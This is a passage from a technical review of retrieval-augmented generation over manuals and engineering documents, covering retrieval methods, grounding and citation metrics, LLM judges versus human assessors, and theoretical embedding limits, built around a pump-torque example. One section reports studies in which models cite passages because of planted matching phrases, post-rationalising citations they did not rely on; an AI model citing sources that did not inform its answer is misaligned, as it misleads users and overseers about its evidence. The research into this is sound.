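The differences in retrieval lead to smaller differences in the generated answers. According to an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Pro answered 64.9% of the public questions correctly from reranked text, 64.5% from page images and 65.7% from both together. With images of exactly the right pages, it reached 72.6%, so more than a quarter of its answers were wrong even with perfect retrieval.

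The main practical drawback of late interaction is the storage it needs. Priya, Jyesta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-Performance Multimodal Discovery*, indexed 3,612 pages of textbooks with ColPali, which produced more than 4 million embeddings. *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026), a report from IBM, describes a model that needs about 590 embeddings per page. These take up 147 KiB per page, or about 140 GiB for a million pages, compared with 1.5 KiB for a single embedding of the whole page.

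IBM's model also produces a single embedding per page, so a search can use it to find 100 likely pages and apply late interaction only to those. On the first version of ViDoRe, this two-stage search scored 86.1, compared with 86.4 for late interaction over every page and 74.5 for the single embedding alone. The late-interaction vectors must still be stored, but merging similar ones down to 128 per page shrinks the index by 78% and keeps 98.8% of the quality.

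### Sending questions to databases and graphs

The pump's temperature is one value in one column, and similarity search is a roundabout way to find it. Many pipelines include a router, often a language model, that decides which source should handle a question or part of one. For a relational database, a model then writes a query in SQL, the standard database language:

```
SELECT ambient_temp_c, thread_condition
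FROM assets
WHERE tag = 'P-204B';
```

The database runs this query without an error, but the technician needs the column "operating_temp_c". If the room is at 35 °C, the generator will use the 95 N·m row, apply the 10% reduction and answer 85.5 N·m instead of 76.5 N·m. A syntax check can't catch this. Returning the column name with the value at least gives the generator and the technician a chance to detect the error from the word "ambient".

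Other query errors return no data. If the database spells the tag "P204B", the query above finds no rows, and a poorly designed pipeline may report that the plant has no such pump. Data is also missing when a router sends the whole question to the manuals, because the generator receives the torque table without the temperature. Some conditions appear only in prose, such as a procedure that applies above 80 °C. As *NumColBERT* (2026) points out, SQL can't fully cover those, so the text search has to handle numbers as well.

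A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things. One link could connect P-204B to its manual, and another could record that revision C of the manual supersedes revision B. Following links is exact, so a graph suits revisions and cross-references. Errors come mostly from building the graph. Software that extracts links from text may miss some, or merge P-204A and P-204B into one item, so that queries about either pump return facts about both. If the software reverses the "supersedes" link, the old value of 90 N·m is treated as current.

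When a question needs several sources, the order of the searches matters too. Xu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *When RAG Meets Query Planning*, warn that in step-by-step retrieval an early mistake carries over into later steps. Their system plans the searches before running any, an idea borrowed from databases. It splits the question into smaller ones, each about a single relation, and arranges them in a tree. It runs independent questions at the same time and uses their answers to resolve the questions above them.

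For the pump, the temperature and the state of the threads are independent, but the right row of Table 12 depends on the temperature. A plan makes that dependence explicit, but a temperature from the wrong column would still lead to the wrong row. Xu and colleagues' system retrieves text at every step, so their results don't measure how often database queries go wrong.

### TechDocRAG: keeping the links between clauses and tables

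*TechDocRAG* (Lee and Choi, 2026) builds a graph whose nodes are the document's clauses, paragraphs, tables, figures, captions, sections and procedure steps. For each node, the system stores the original content, a short summary, identifiers such as clause numbers and parameter names, and metadata such as page and version. Links between nodes record the layout, such as which step follows which, and references, such as a clause citing a table or one version superseding another.

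A small language model first extracts the identifiers from each question and predicts what kind of question it is. Retrieval then has three main steps.

The first is identifier recall. The system scores every element by a weighted sum:

λ₁ × BM25 + λ₂ × identifier match + λ₃ × metadata match

It keeps the top ten and follows their links for up to two hops, choosing links by the kind of question. It follows links to neighbouring steps for a question about a procedure, and to captions and table references for one about a table.

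The second step reranks this larger set and keeps five elements. The new score combines the cosine similarity between the question and each element's summary, how closely the element is linked to the first results, and whether its type suits the question.

In the third step, evidence bundling, the system replaces the summaries with the original content and adds connected material, such as the table a clause cites or the caption of a figure. In the pump example, the system would match "7.3.2" and follow the table reference to Table 12. The asset record would still be missing, because the graph covers only documents.

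Lee and Choi tested the system on four benchmarks of manuals, engineering documents and long PDFs, including DesignQA, using the same generator for every method. Its average answer score was 61.1, compared with 40.8 for a hybrid of BM25 and dense retrieval and 51.8 for VisRAG, which searches page images. On questions that combine text and tables, the system scored 60.5, the hybrid 31.4 and VisRAG 49.5.

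Where annotators had marked the evidence, the strict hit rate rose from 0.510 with the hybrid to 0.942 with TechDocRAG. A strict hit must exactly match the identifier of a marked element, which probably favours a system that stores elements under their identifiers over one that stores plain chunks. The hybrid reached 0.812 when results up to four links away also counted, so many of its misses were close. TechDocRAG's recall in the top ten was 69.2%, which suggests that a hit often didn't include all the evidence.

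They also removed one component at a time:

| Component removed | Answer score | Strict hit rate | Share of evidence links found | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Links between elements | 51.2 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Identifier recall | 54.8 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Choice of links by question type | 55.6 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Summaries | 56.4 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
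| Evidence bundling | 58.2 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Version metadata | 59.4 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Identifier recall affects the hit rate most, but the links affect the answers most. Without the links, the system still finds a marked element for 88% of questions, but the answer score drops by 11 points. This fits the pump case, where answering the question takes more than finding clause 7.3.2. Removing version metadata barely changes the answer score, but a separate measure of whether claims match the requested version falls from 0.78 to 0.32, so an average over all questions can hide this kind of failure.

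Identifier recall is also the weak point. Lee and Choi simulated OCR errors in the clause numbers, parameter names and labels. The hit rate stayed at 1.00 up to 10% corruption, then fell to 0.07 at 20%. If 20% meant that one identifier in five was damaged, most of the others should still have worked. The percentage may instead measure damage within each identifier, with approximate matching coping up to some threshold. Either way, a collection of poor scans could contain enough errors to cause a similar drop. Losing links did much less harm. With 30% of them removed, the system still recovered 93% of the evidence links.

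The 20-point lead may overstate how much a plant would gain. Lee and Choi used just over 7,500 of the roughly 29,000 questions in the four benchmarks. They call this subset balanced but give no selection rule. If it has more questions with explicit clause and table numbers than technicians would ask, a method that depends on those numbers will look more useful than it would be in practice. The evidence that links matter is stronger, because it comes from ablations that compare versions of the same system.

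### Searching repeatedly, or loading everything

All these methods can run once per question. An agent, here a language model that can call search tools, can instead read the first results and search again. It could read clause 7.3.2, find the reference to Table 12, open the table and then look up the pump's temperature.

On the Indian accounts, the agent from Tamang and colleagues answered 58.8% of the questions correctly using plain text search, an outline of the document and a tool for reading a range of lines. An agent with the same model and number of turns, but only dense retrieval, answered 27.5% correctly, so repeated searching was not enough on its own. The agent with dense retrieval also gave the most answers containing figures absent from its retrieved text, 21 out of 51.

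The agent's lead over a single BM25 search, which scored 51.0%, could easily be chance. The agent was right and BM25 wrong on 13 questions, and the reverse happened on 9. The agent also cost almost three times as much per question. Tamang and colleagues wrote the questions themselves and added some after an earlier set showed no significant differences, a problem they disclose.

A larger test found a similar result about tools. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 either an embedding-based search tool or direct access to the files through ordinary command-line tools. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions, direct access raised accuracy from 69.0% to 80.0% and cut the cost by 29%. The gain came mostly from searching more precisely inside documents that the agent had already found. The test used general web documents, though,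 and scanned drawings contain little text to search.

*APEX-Searcher* (2026) reports that agents can lose track of the task or repeat searches, and *LongSeeker* (2026) reports that accumulating every result gradually degrades the context. Direct search also becomes harder to manage as the collection grows. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) describes one remedy, using BM25 to select a smaller set of files first.

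If the collection is small enough, a pipeline can skip retrieval and put whole documents in the context. Hamilton, Singh and colleagues tested this in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) with the manuals for a milling machine, a lathe and a robot arm. They asked two small OpenAI models 162 safety questions. With all three manuals in the context, 73.1% of the answers were correct, compared with 65.4% for dense retrieval and about 61% for keyword retrieval. Using the full manuals took roughly 248,000 tokens per question instead of 8,400 and cost 26 times as much. Response times were similar.

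Full access gave the right answer in 52 cases where dense retrieval failed, but dense retrieval was right in 27 cases where full access failed. Some of the remaining errors come from the scoring. The LLM judge marked several reasonable refusals as wrong because the expected answer relied on information outside the manuals' text. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) summarises an earlier benchmark, LaRA, in which long context did better on reasoning and comparison, and retrieval did better at refusing questions that the documents couldn't answer.

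As a compromise, Hamilton and colleagues suggest identifying the machine first and loading only the relevant sections of its manual. For the pump, the system could look it up in a database and then load the current manual. Loading the whole server folder would also bring in the superseded revision.

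## How grounding is scored and how well the scores match human judgement

A score for a retrieval-augmented answer can measure what the search found, whether the context supports the answer, whether the citations point to the right places, or whether the answer is true. Researchers usually compute each of these as a fraction, and the same answer to the pump question can score very differently on each.

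### Scoring one answer by hand

Suppose chunking has separated Table 12 from its footnote. The full evidence is then four chunks: clause 7.3.2, the table, the footnote and the asset record. The search returns five chunks, including all of these except the footnote, plus two irrelevant passages about couplings.

retrieval recall = relevant chunks retrieved / all relevant chunks = 3/4 = 0.75

retrieval precision = relevant chunks retrieved / all chunks retrieved = 3/5 = 0.60

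The generator writes three sentences, each with one claim and one citation:

| Claim | Cited source | Does the context support it? | Does the cited source support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-204B runs at 120 °C | Asset record | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Above 80 °C, the table gives 85 N·m | Table 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The bolts on P-204B need 85 N·m | Clause 7.3.2 | Yes | No | No |

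The usual grounding score, which many tools call faithfulness, is

grounding = claims that the context supports / all claims = 3/3 = 1.00

Without the footnote, 85 N·m follows from the table and the temperature, so the answer is fully grounded but still wrong.

Citation scores check each claim against the source it names:

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations = 2/3

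citation recall = claims that their citations support / all claims = 2/3

The third citation fails because Clause 7.3.2 only refers the reader to Table 12. Deleting that citation would raise precision (the share of citations that support their claims) to 2/2, but recall (the share of claims supported by their citations) would stay at 2/3.

None of these scores shows that the torque is wrong. Detecting that error requires a reference answer, which an expert might write as four facts: the pump runs at 120 °C, the table value is 85 N·m, lubricated threads reduce it by 10%, and the result is 76.5 N·m. Two of the generated answer's three claims agree with the reference (claim precision 0.67), and the answer covers two of the four facts (claim recall 0.50). Both scores still weight the temperature and the final torque equally, although the technician will use only the final torque.

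In nugget scoring, an assessor lists the facts, or nuggets, that a good answer should contain and marks the essential ones as vital. The score can then weight vital nuggets differently from the rest.

vital score = vital nuggets fully present in the answer / all vital nuggets

If the assessor marks the 10% reduction and the final torque as vital, this answer scores 0/2.

An answer can also be true but score as ungrounded. Suppose the context contains the whole manual but no asset record, and the generator writes that the pump runs at 120 °C, that its threads are lubricated and that the bolts need 76.5 N·m. All three claims are true, but the grounding score is 0/3 because nothing in the context describes this pump. Adding the asset record to the context would raise the same answer's score to 3/3.

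### Splitting answers and checking claims

To score grounding automatically, a language model first rewrites the answer as short statements. This can remove a condition that a statement needs. For example, "The table gives 85 N·m" is misleading if the original answer said the value applies only above 80 °C. Wallat and colleagues describe a similar problem with citations attached to single words. In an answer about penguins, a checker can't assess a citation on "tallest" without knowing which animal the word describes.

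The next step is an entailment check, which tests whether a source text implies a statement. Some systems use a small classifier trained for this task, and others use an LLM judge.

The amount of text the checker sees at once affects the score. The claim that P-204B needs 76.5 N·m depends on the table, the footnote and the asset record together. A checker that reads only one of them should find partial support at best, so a correctly cited sentence could get only partial credit. This probably lowers scores more for technical answers that combine sources than for simple factual ones.

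Much of current practice goes back to *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), which proposed scores that need no reference answers. A language model splits the answer into statements and judges whether the retrieved context supports each one. The faithfulness score is the share of statements judged to be supported. Context relevance is the share of retrieved sentences that the model considers crucial to the question. Irrelevant sentences lower this score, but a context can score 1.0 and still lack a footnote needed to answer the question.

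To score answer relevance, the model writes questions that the answer would fit, and the software compares their embeddings with the real question's. Es and colleagues deliberately exclude factual accuracy from this measure. Answers of 85 N·m and 76.5 N·m would score about the same, because the model would write nearly the same questions from either one.

The Ragas paper tested its scores on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. Human annotators chose the more faithful of two answers to each question, and Ragas made the same choice 95% of the time. It agreed with the annotators on 78% of the comparisons for answer relevance and 70% for context relevance. The faithfulness comparison was much easier than spotting one wrong digit in an otherwise grounded answer, because ChatGPT had written one answer with access to the page and the other without.

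*ARES* (2023) replaced the general prompts with separate judge models for context relevance, faithfulness and answer relevance. On average, it was 59.3 percentage points more accurate than Ragas on context relevance and 14.4 points more accurate on answer relevance.

*RAGChecker* (2024) splits both the generated answer and a reference answer into claims. Comparing the two sets gives the claim precision and recall from the pump example, as *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering* (2025) explains. This comparison can catch an answer that is grounded but wrong, though someone has to write the reference answer.

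The basic methods have changed little since. *ragR* (2026), a toolkit for the statistics language R, offers four Ragas-based scores: context precision, context recall, faithfulness and answer relevance. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) extends claim-level scoring to sources that include images, audio and video. Es and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge, while studies from late 2026 use newer models such as GPT-5.4.

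### Comparing judges with human assessors

The largest comparison of human and automatic grounding scores comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared evaluations backed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) covers 45 submitted systems and 36 questions from Bing search logs. NIST assessors and GPT-4o each read an answer sentence and the first passage it cited, then rated the support as full, partial or none, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0 in the citation scores.

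On 6,742 pairs that the assessors marked from scratch, GPT-4o chose the same label 56% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance alone would produce about 34% agreement, given how often GPT-4o and the assessors used each label. This gives a κ of about 0.33, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o was also more lenient, finding no support in 18% of the pairs, compared with 35% for the assessors.

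On another 4,165 pairs, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Seeing the label may have helped them notice evidence, or it may have biased them towards agreeing. The two sets also used different questions, which could explain some of the rise.

The human labels weren't always right either. Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the first assessor disagreed. Among the pairs originally marked from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o on 51% and with the first assessor on 31%. Some assessors had missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as ignoring an unsupported detail at the end of a sentence, which is where a torque instruction might state an exception.

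A newer judge model was also lenient. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from NIST assessors with those from GPT-OSS 120B on 17 questions. The model gave nearly every system a higher score than the assessors did. One system's citation recall was 0.48 under the assessors' labels and 0.79 under the model's, which moved it from 17th place to 6th, but the overall order of the systems was similar.

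The same evaluation shows why systems shouldn't be judged on support scores alone. The system that humans scored highest for support (0.84) scored only 0.06 for vital nuggets, the lowest of the 20 systems with manual nugget scores. Its name, "no-llm-refined", suggests that it copied sentences from the sources without using a language model, which would explain both scores. The system with the highest vital nugget score (0.39) scored only 0.36 for support.

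Nugget scores also work better for ranking systems than for checking individual answers. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write the nuggets and match them to the answers. They compared its scores with those of human assessors, who edited draft nuggets and did the matching by hand. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ was 0.89 for rankings of whole systems, but averaged 0.49 for rankings of the answers to a single question.

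When people edited the nuggets and GPT-4o did only the matching, the figure for single questions rose to 0.66. Editing took an assessor about an hour per question, compared with about two and a half hours for writing nuggets from scratch. Editing may be worth the time when a question has safety consequences. Pradeep and colleagues consider the fully automatic version inadequate for debugging individual answers.

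### How reliable the human labels are

Some researchers build datasets of answers in which people have labelled the hallucinations, for testing automatic detectors. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes two. RAGTruth has about 18,000 responses with word-level labels, and DelucionQA covers questions about car manuals.

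*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers, some with contexts as long as 94,000 characters. After two rounds of training, single annotators were only about 77% accurate, compared with 89% when two of them agreed. The researchers therefore collected up to six labels per sentence.

An LLM judge matched the final labels 75% of the time. It flagged 82% of the ungrounded answers, but 40% of the answers it flagged were grounded. About 65% of the answers in the set are grounded, so approving every answer would match the labels about 65% of the time. The questions are harder than average, though, because Chen and colleagues selected ones where a model's first answer shared few words with the reference.

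Error detection was worse for longer contexts. The judge's F1, which here balances missed errors against false alarms, fell from 0.71 for contexts under 1,000 characters to 0.62 for those over 5,000. The F1 of a detector fine-tuned on labelled examples fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Five thousand characters is only two or three pages, much shorter than a manual.

A team that tests its judge by inserting obvious mistakes could greatly overestimate its reliability. The fine-tuned method reached an F1 of 0.996 on a set whose wrong answers were deliberately generated with a model, but only 0.66 to 0.67 on sets of natural errors.

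Labels for whole answers can also hide mistakes in individual sentences. *Averaging Bias* (2026) describes a check of 492 sentences from 100 summaries. The most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of the sentences, depending on the dataset. A smaller model disagreed on up to 29%.

### Numbers, documents and specialist questions

LLM judges do better when they have a reference answer. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) compares an LLM judge with rule-based scoring on answers that were numbers, times, sets or named items. Software put the answers into a standard form and compared them with the reference by fixed rules. The software marked 46.8% of the answers correct and the LLM judge 47.3%, and the two differed by less than one percentage point for each type of answer.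 These close averages could hide errors that cancel out, but they don't suggest that the judge was generally too generous about numbers.

People also agree well when they compare answers with a reference. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), three expert annotators did this for each of 1,994 answers from six datasets, two of which came from PDF files. Their agreement was 0.79 on a version of kappa for several raters, far above the 0.33 between GPT-4o and the TREC assessors. Comparing two short answers is easier than searching a long passage for support.

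Agreement between automatic scores and human judgement varies more when there is no reference answer. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two specialists in RAG evaluation scored 50 general-knowledge answers for faithfulness. Their scores correlated at 0.96 with each other and at least 0.77 with those of a GPT-5.1 judge using the Ragas method.

*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) reports a weaker result for a student policy assistant. GPT-5.4 and human raters gave almost the same average grounding score (1.67 and 1.63 out of 2), but κ was only 0.40, so they often disagreed about individual answers. For correctness, GPT-5.4 averaged 1.44 and the raters 1.24, and κ was 0.14. GPT-5.4 saw the retrieved chunks, which help in judging grounding but don't show whether the policy itself is right.

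None of these studies measures how often a judge misses a wrong unit or a misread drawing. DelucionQA, which covers car manuals, comes closest in subject, but a manual's prose is easier to check than a table with merged headers. Good agreement with human judgement on Wikipedia questions is therefore weak evidence that a judge would notice 85 lbf·ft in place of 85 N·m.

### Whether the model used the source it cites

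Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the source supports the claim and helped cause the model to make it. This is a stricter standard than the Ragas faithfulness score.

One study tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model, on real questions with Wikipedia passages. After the model had answered with citations, the researchers took a short phrase it had cited, typically two to four tokens long, appended it to a different passage and asked the question again. A bare phrase like "Emperor penguin" explains nothing, so a new citation to that passage suggests that the model settles on an answer first and then looks for matching words. The researchers call this post-rationalisation.

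Among the cases where the original statement reappeared, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but the model hadn't cited it before, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. The 57% measures how often the model cited a relevant passage containing a planted phrase, so it doesn't mean that 57% of everyday citations are unfaithful.

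Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added the missing control by measuring how often the model cites the same passage with nothing planted in it. For passages the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer, planting appeared to succeed 79% to 90% of the time under a looser measure that counted a citation anywhere in the answer. Without planting, the rate was 100%, because they had chosen passages that the model already cited. The high rates therefore did not measure the effect of planting.

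The control rate for relevant but uncited passages is zero by design, so the effect is real. Khan and Bhuyan used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The citation moved to the planted passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three Wikipedia datasets, and for 2.9% on a set of web questions. Other researchers had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and these agents did no better overall.

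The paper's claim that about one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia questions also goes a little too far. The test shows that four copied words can redirect a citation, but not what the model relied on when it wrote the original answer, before anyone changed the passages.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, argue that tests of inputs and outputs can't settle that question, because a model may produce identical text from memory and from a document. They looked inside Llama-3.1-8B instead. They ran the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, copied internal values from one run to the other, and watched whether the model became more likely to start a citation.

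When the document said that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, the model's decision to cite it depended heavily on whether "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than the researchers had expected. If larger models use the same shortcut, they could cite a passage just because it contains the tag P-204B. So far the detailed evidence comes from one small model and very short documents.

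Another approach is to remove a source and ask the question again. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses this test to define a source's influence, and uses the results to train models to report what they relied on. In an example from *ProvenAI* (2026), an answer cited exactly the right two documents. Removing one of them had little effect, but removing any of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations.

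The removal test can miss a source that the answer depends on when the collection contains duplicates. If the context has two copies of Table 12, removing either leaves the answer unchanged, even though the answer depends on having one of them. Removing the asset record is a better test, because if the answer stays at 76.5 N·m without it, the value was a guess or came from elsewhere.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes

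A judge that resembles the generator may accept the same errors. When Thakur and colleagues rechecked pairs on which GPT-4o and the NIST assessors had disagreed, Llama-3.1 405B agreed with GPT-4o far more than with the assessors (κ of 0.60 compared with −0.20 on the pairs marked from scratch). Both models labelled about half of the rechecked pairs as partial support. Any judge that agreed with GPT-4o on a pair in this sample had to disagree with the assessors, but a κ of 0.60 still suggests that models from different companies can judge support in similar ways.

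Chen and colleagues measured how much testing a detector against an LLM's labels, instead of human ones, can inflate its score. A detector that used an LLM judge with a few worked examples had an F1 of 0.93 against labels from another LLM judge, but 0.69 against human labels.

The problem also affects systems that use the judge's methods to improve their own results. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) cites work by Clarke and Dietz in which an automatic relevance judge stopped being reliable under this kind of circularity. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) says judges can also be biased by an answer's length, wordiness and position.

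For technical documents, whether the judge model reads the same input as the generator may matter more than whether the two models have similar habits. If the parser drops the footnote, a judge from any company that sees only the parsed text will approve the 85 N·m value.

For numbers, ordinary code can replace the judge. It reads the value and unit of each answer, converts both to the same unit and accepts the answer if the difference is within a set tolerance. If the reference answer is 76.5 N·m, an answer of 56.4 lbf·ft should pass because it is the same torque after rounding, while 76.5 lbf·ft should fail because it is about 104 N·m.

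This check needs a reference value. A simpler rule, like the guard in Dall'Acqua and Kortemeyer's system, rejects any number that appears in neither the question nor the sources. On the pump question, it would accept 85 N·m and reject the correct 76.5 N·m, which no document contains. A better check would recompute 85 × 0.9 from the cited values, though it would still need a way to determine which values apply.

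Expert marking is the most direct remedy, but few teams can afford it for every answer. *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (2025) describes a method called prediction-powered inference, in which experts mark a random sample and the software uses their labels to correct the judge's average:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers + (experts' rate − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose a judge approves 90% of 5,000 answers. On a random sample of 200 of these answers, it approves 91% and experts approve 82%. The corrected rate is 90 + (82 − 91) = 81%. This gives a better estimate of how often the system fails, but it doesn't identify which of the other 4,800 answers are wrong.

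A mixed panel uses judges from different model families and takes a majority vote. If three judges are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the panel is no better than one judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore treats the correlation between judges' errors as a separate property to measure.

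*Little Brains, Big Feats* (2026) describes a panel of three judge models, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4.7. The selection favoured models that identified bad answers well and agreed with the overall consensus. Favouring agreement could undermine the purpose of a panel, because a judge that catches an error the others miss will disagree with the consensus. Even a varied panel can't detect that a footnote is missing if the footnote was never in the judges' input, so someone still has to compare a sample of answers with the original pages.

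## What theory says about retrieval limits and accumulated error

Suppose a pipeline has five stages and each one succeeds on 95% of questions. If all five must succeed and their failures are independent, the pipeline answers 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of questions correctly. To reach 95% overall, each stage would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

Independence means that a failure at one stage doesn't make failure at another more or less likely. Real pipelines often break this assumption. For example, a poor scan can garble a table, which gives it a misleading embedding and also makes the generator more likely to err. When failures cluster on the same questions, fewer questions fail in total. *Odds Law* (2026) bounds the overall success rate without assuming independence. The rate is 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 75% if no two stages ever fail on the same question, and 95% if they always fail together.

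Multiplying the stages' success rates also works without independence if engineers measure each stage only on questions that every earlier stage handled correctly. For example, they could test the generator only on questions for which the search found all the evidence.

The model also assumes that no later stage repairs an earlier failure. But a second search may find the table that the first one missed, or the generator may ignore an irrelevant chunk. In *From Logs to Faults* (2026), 37% of the runs with a faulty stage still ended in a correct answer, so the simple product can underestimate how often the system answers correctly.

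It is also hard to tell whether one error caused the next. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (2026) estimates this by counting how often errors at neighbouring stages occur together, and calls separating propagation from coincidence an open problem. If a bad scan caused both errors, fixing the first stage might not fix the second.

### When parsing drops the footnote

A later stage can repair an error only if it has the necessary information. Suppose two pump manuals are identical except that one footnote reduces the torque by 10% and the other by 20%. If the parser drops both footnotes, the two parsed records are the same, and no reranker or generator working only from those records can determine whether the correct torque for a given pump is 76.5 N·m or 68 N·m.

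Information theory has a general form of this argument, the data-processing inequality:

I(page; answer) ≤ I(page; parsed record)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality holds when the answer depends on the page only through the parsed record.

A system can escape the limit if it has another source for the missing footnote. The generator may have learned the manual's contents in training, though that is unlikely for a private document. The footnote may also survive in a second copy, such as a stored page image or a service bulletin. Otherwise, the generator's answer is a guess. A guess of 10%, based on general engineering practice, would be right for only one of the two pumps.

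It helps if the parser leaves a trace of what it lost. The generator can't recover the 10% from a heading that reads "Bolt torque†", but it can detect from the dagger that a note is missing and decline to answer. A parser that deletes the dagger as a stray symbol removes that warning.

*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) points out that embedding also loses information, because it compresses a text of any length into a fixed-length list of numbers. The system normally keeps the original text, so this loss affects finding a chunk but not reading it. Large collections often use an approximate index, which saves time by not comparing the question with every chunk. According to *VecDBLens* (2026), such an index can't systematically recover relevance that the embedding has lost, so exact search over the same embeddings sets the upper limit on retrieval quality. Keyword search isn't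 subject to that limit, which helps with part numbers and other numerals.

### How many combinations an embedding can return

Embeddings with a fixed number of dimensions also can't return every possible combination of documents. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) prove this for a collection of n documents in which any set of k might be the right answer to some question. Each embedding has d dimensions and a length of 1, and every right document must score at least 2γ above every wrong one, where γ is a safety margin against noise and rounding.

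The proof has four steps:

1. Take two different right answers, such as documents {A, C} and {B, C}. The question for {A, C} must score A above B by at least 2γ, and the question for {B, C} must score B above A by at least 2γ.
2. One question embedding can't do both. The two embeddings must in fact lie at least 2γ apart, and the same goes for any other pair of answer sets.
3. Draw a ball of radius γ around each question embedding. The balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside one large ball of radius 1 + γ.
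4. In d dimensions, volume grows with the radius to the power d. The large ball therefore has room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ small ones.

The number of possible answer sets, written C(n, k), can't exceed that number of balls, so

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, the bound is 12 dimensions for all pairs, 52 for all sets of ten and 425 for all sets of 100. The largest research models have about 4,096 dimensions. If the pump question needs four chunks out of 10,000, the bound is 15, so the proof alone is little cause for concern at a plant.

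The bound is a minimum, and real requirements may be much higher. Weller and colleagues also left out the language model and adjusted the embeddings directly to fit the answers. Handling all pairs from 100 documents took more than 18 dimensions, while the bound is 4. They extended the curve from these tests to estimate that 1,024 dimensions would stop being enough at about 4 million documents. This estimate goes far beyond the tests, which used at most 45 dimensions.

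### The LIMIT test

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, which has 50,000 short profiles of people and the things they like, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?" Each question has exactly two correct profiles. These all come from the same 46 profiles, which form 1,035 possible pairs, so the questions cover nearly every pair. A smaller version contains only those 46 profiles.

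The table gives each method's recall as a percentage:

| Search method | First 100 results, 50,000 profiles | First 2 results, 46 profiles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| Gemini Embedding | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| Promptriever, the best single-embedding model | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, with late interaction | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25 | 93.6 | 97.8 |

The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given all 46 profiles at once. The task is easy for a model that can compare the question with the text directly.

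BM25 does well partly because it has a separate dimension for every word, so the limit hardly affects it. It also benefits when questions repeat the profiles' wording. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version's profiles with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 38.9%.

### Is the number of dimensions really to blame?

Later researchers accept that the limit exists but mostly doubt that it explains the LIMIT scores. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, point out that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to separate right from wrong documents when each question has at most k right ones. For LIMIT that means five dimensions, and the models that failed have 1,024 or more. But the gap between the scores of right and wrong documents can be tiny, and Weller and colleagues note that this kind of construction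 generally needs infinite precision.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, show that the number of dimensions needed for nearly the best possible safety margin grows roughly as k × log(n/k), where k is the set size and n is the number of chunks. For sets of four, going from 10,000 chunks to 10 million would less than double the number of dimensions needed. They also found that another training formula succeeded in far fewer dimensions than the one behind Weller and colleagues' curve, so the curve partly reflects the training method.

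Wang, Yin and colleagues show in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* that, in a large collection, the guaranteed gap for sets of k documents can't exceed about 1/√k. For sets of 100 documents the limit is about 0.1, but the figure of 425 dimensions assumes a gap of 0.2. No number of dimensions could provide that gap for every set, so 425 shouldn't be read as a target for a bigger model.

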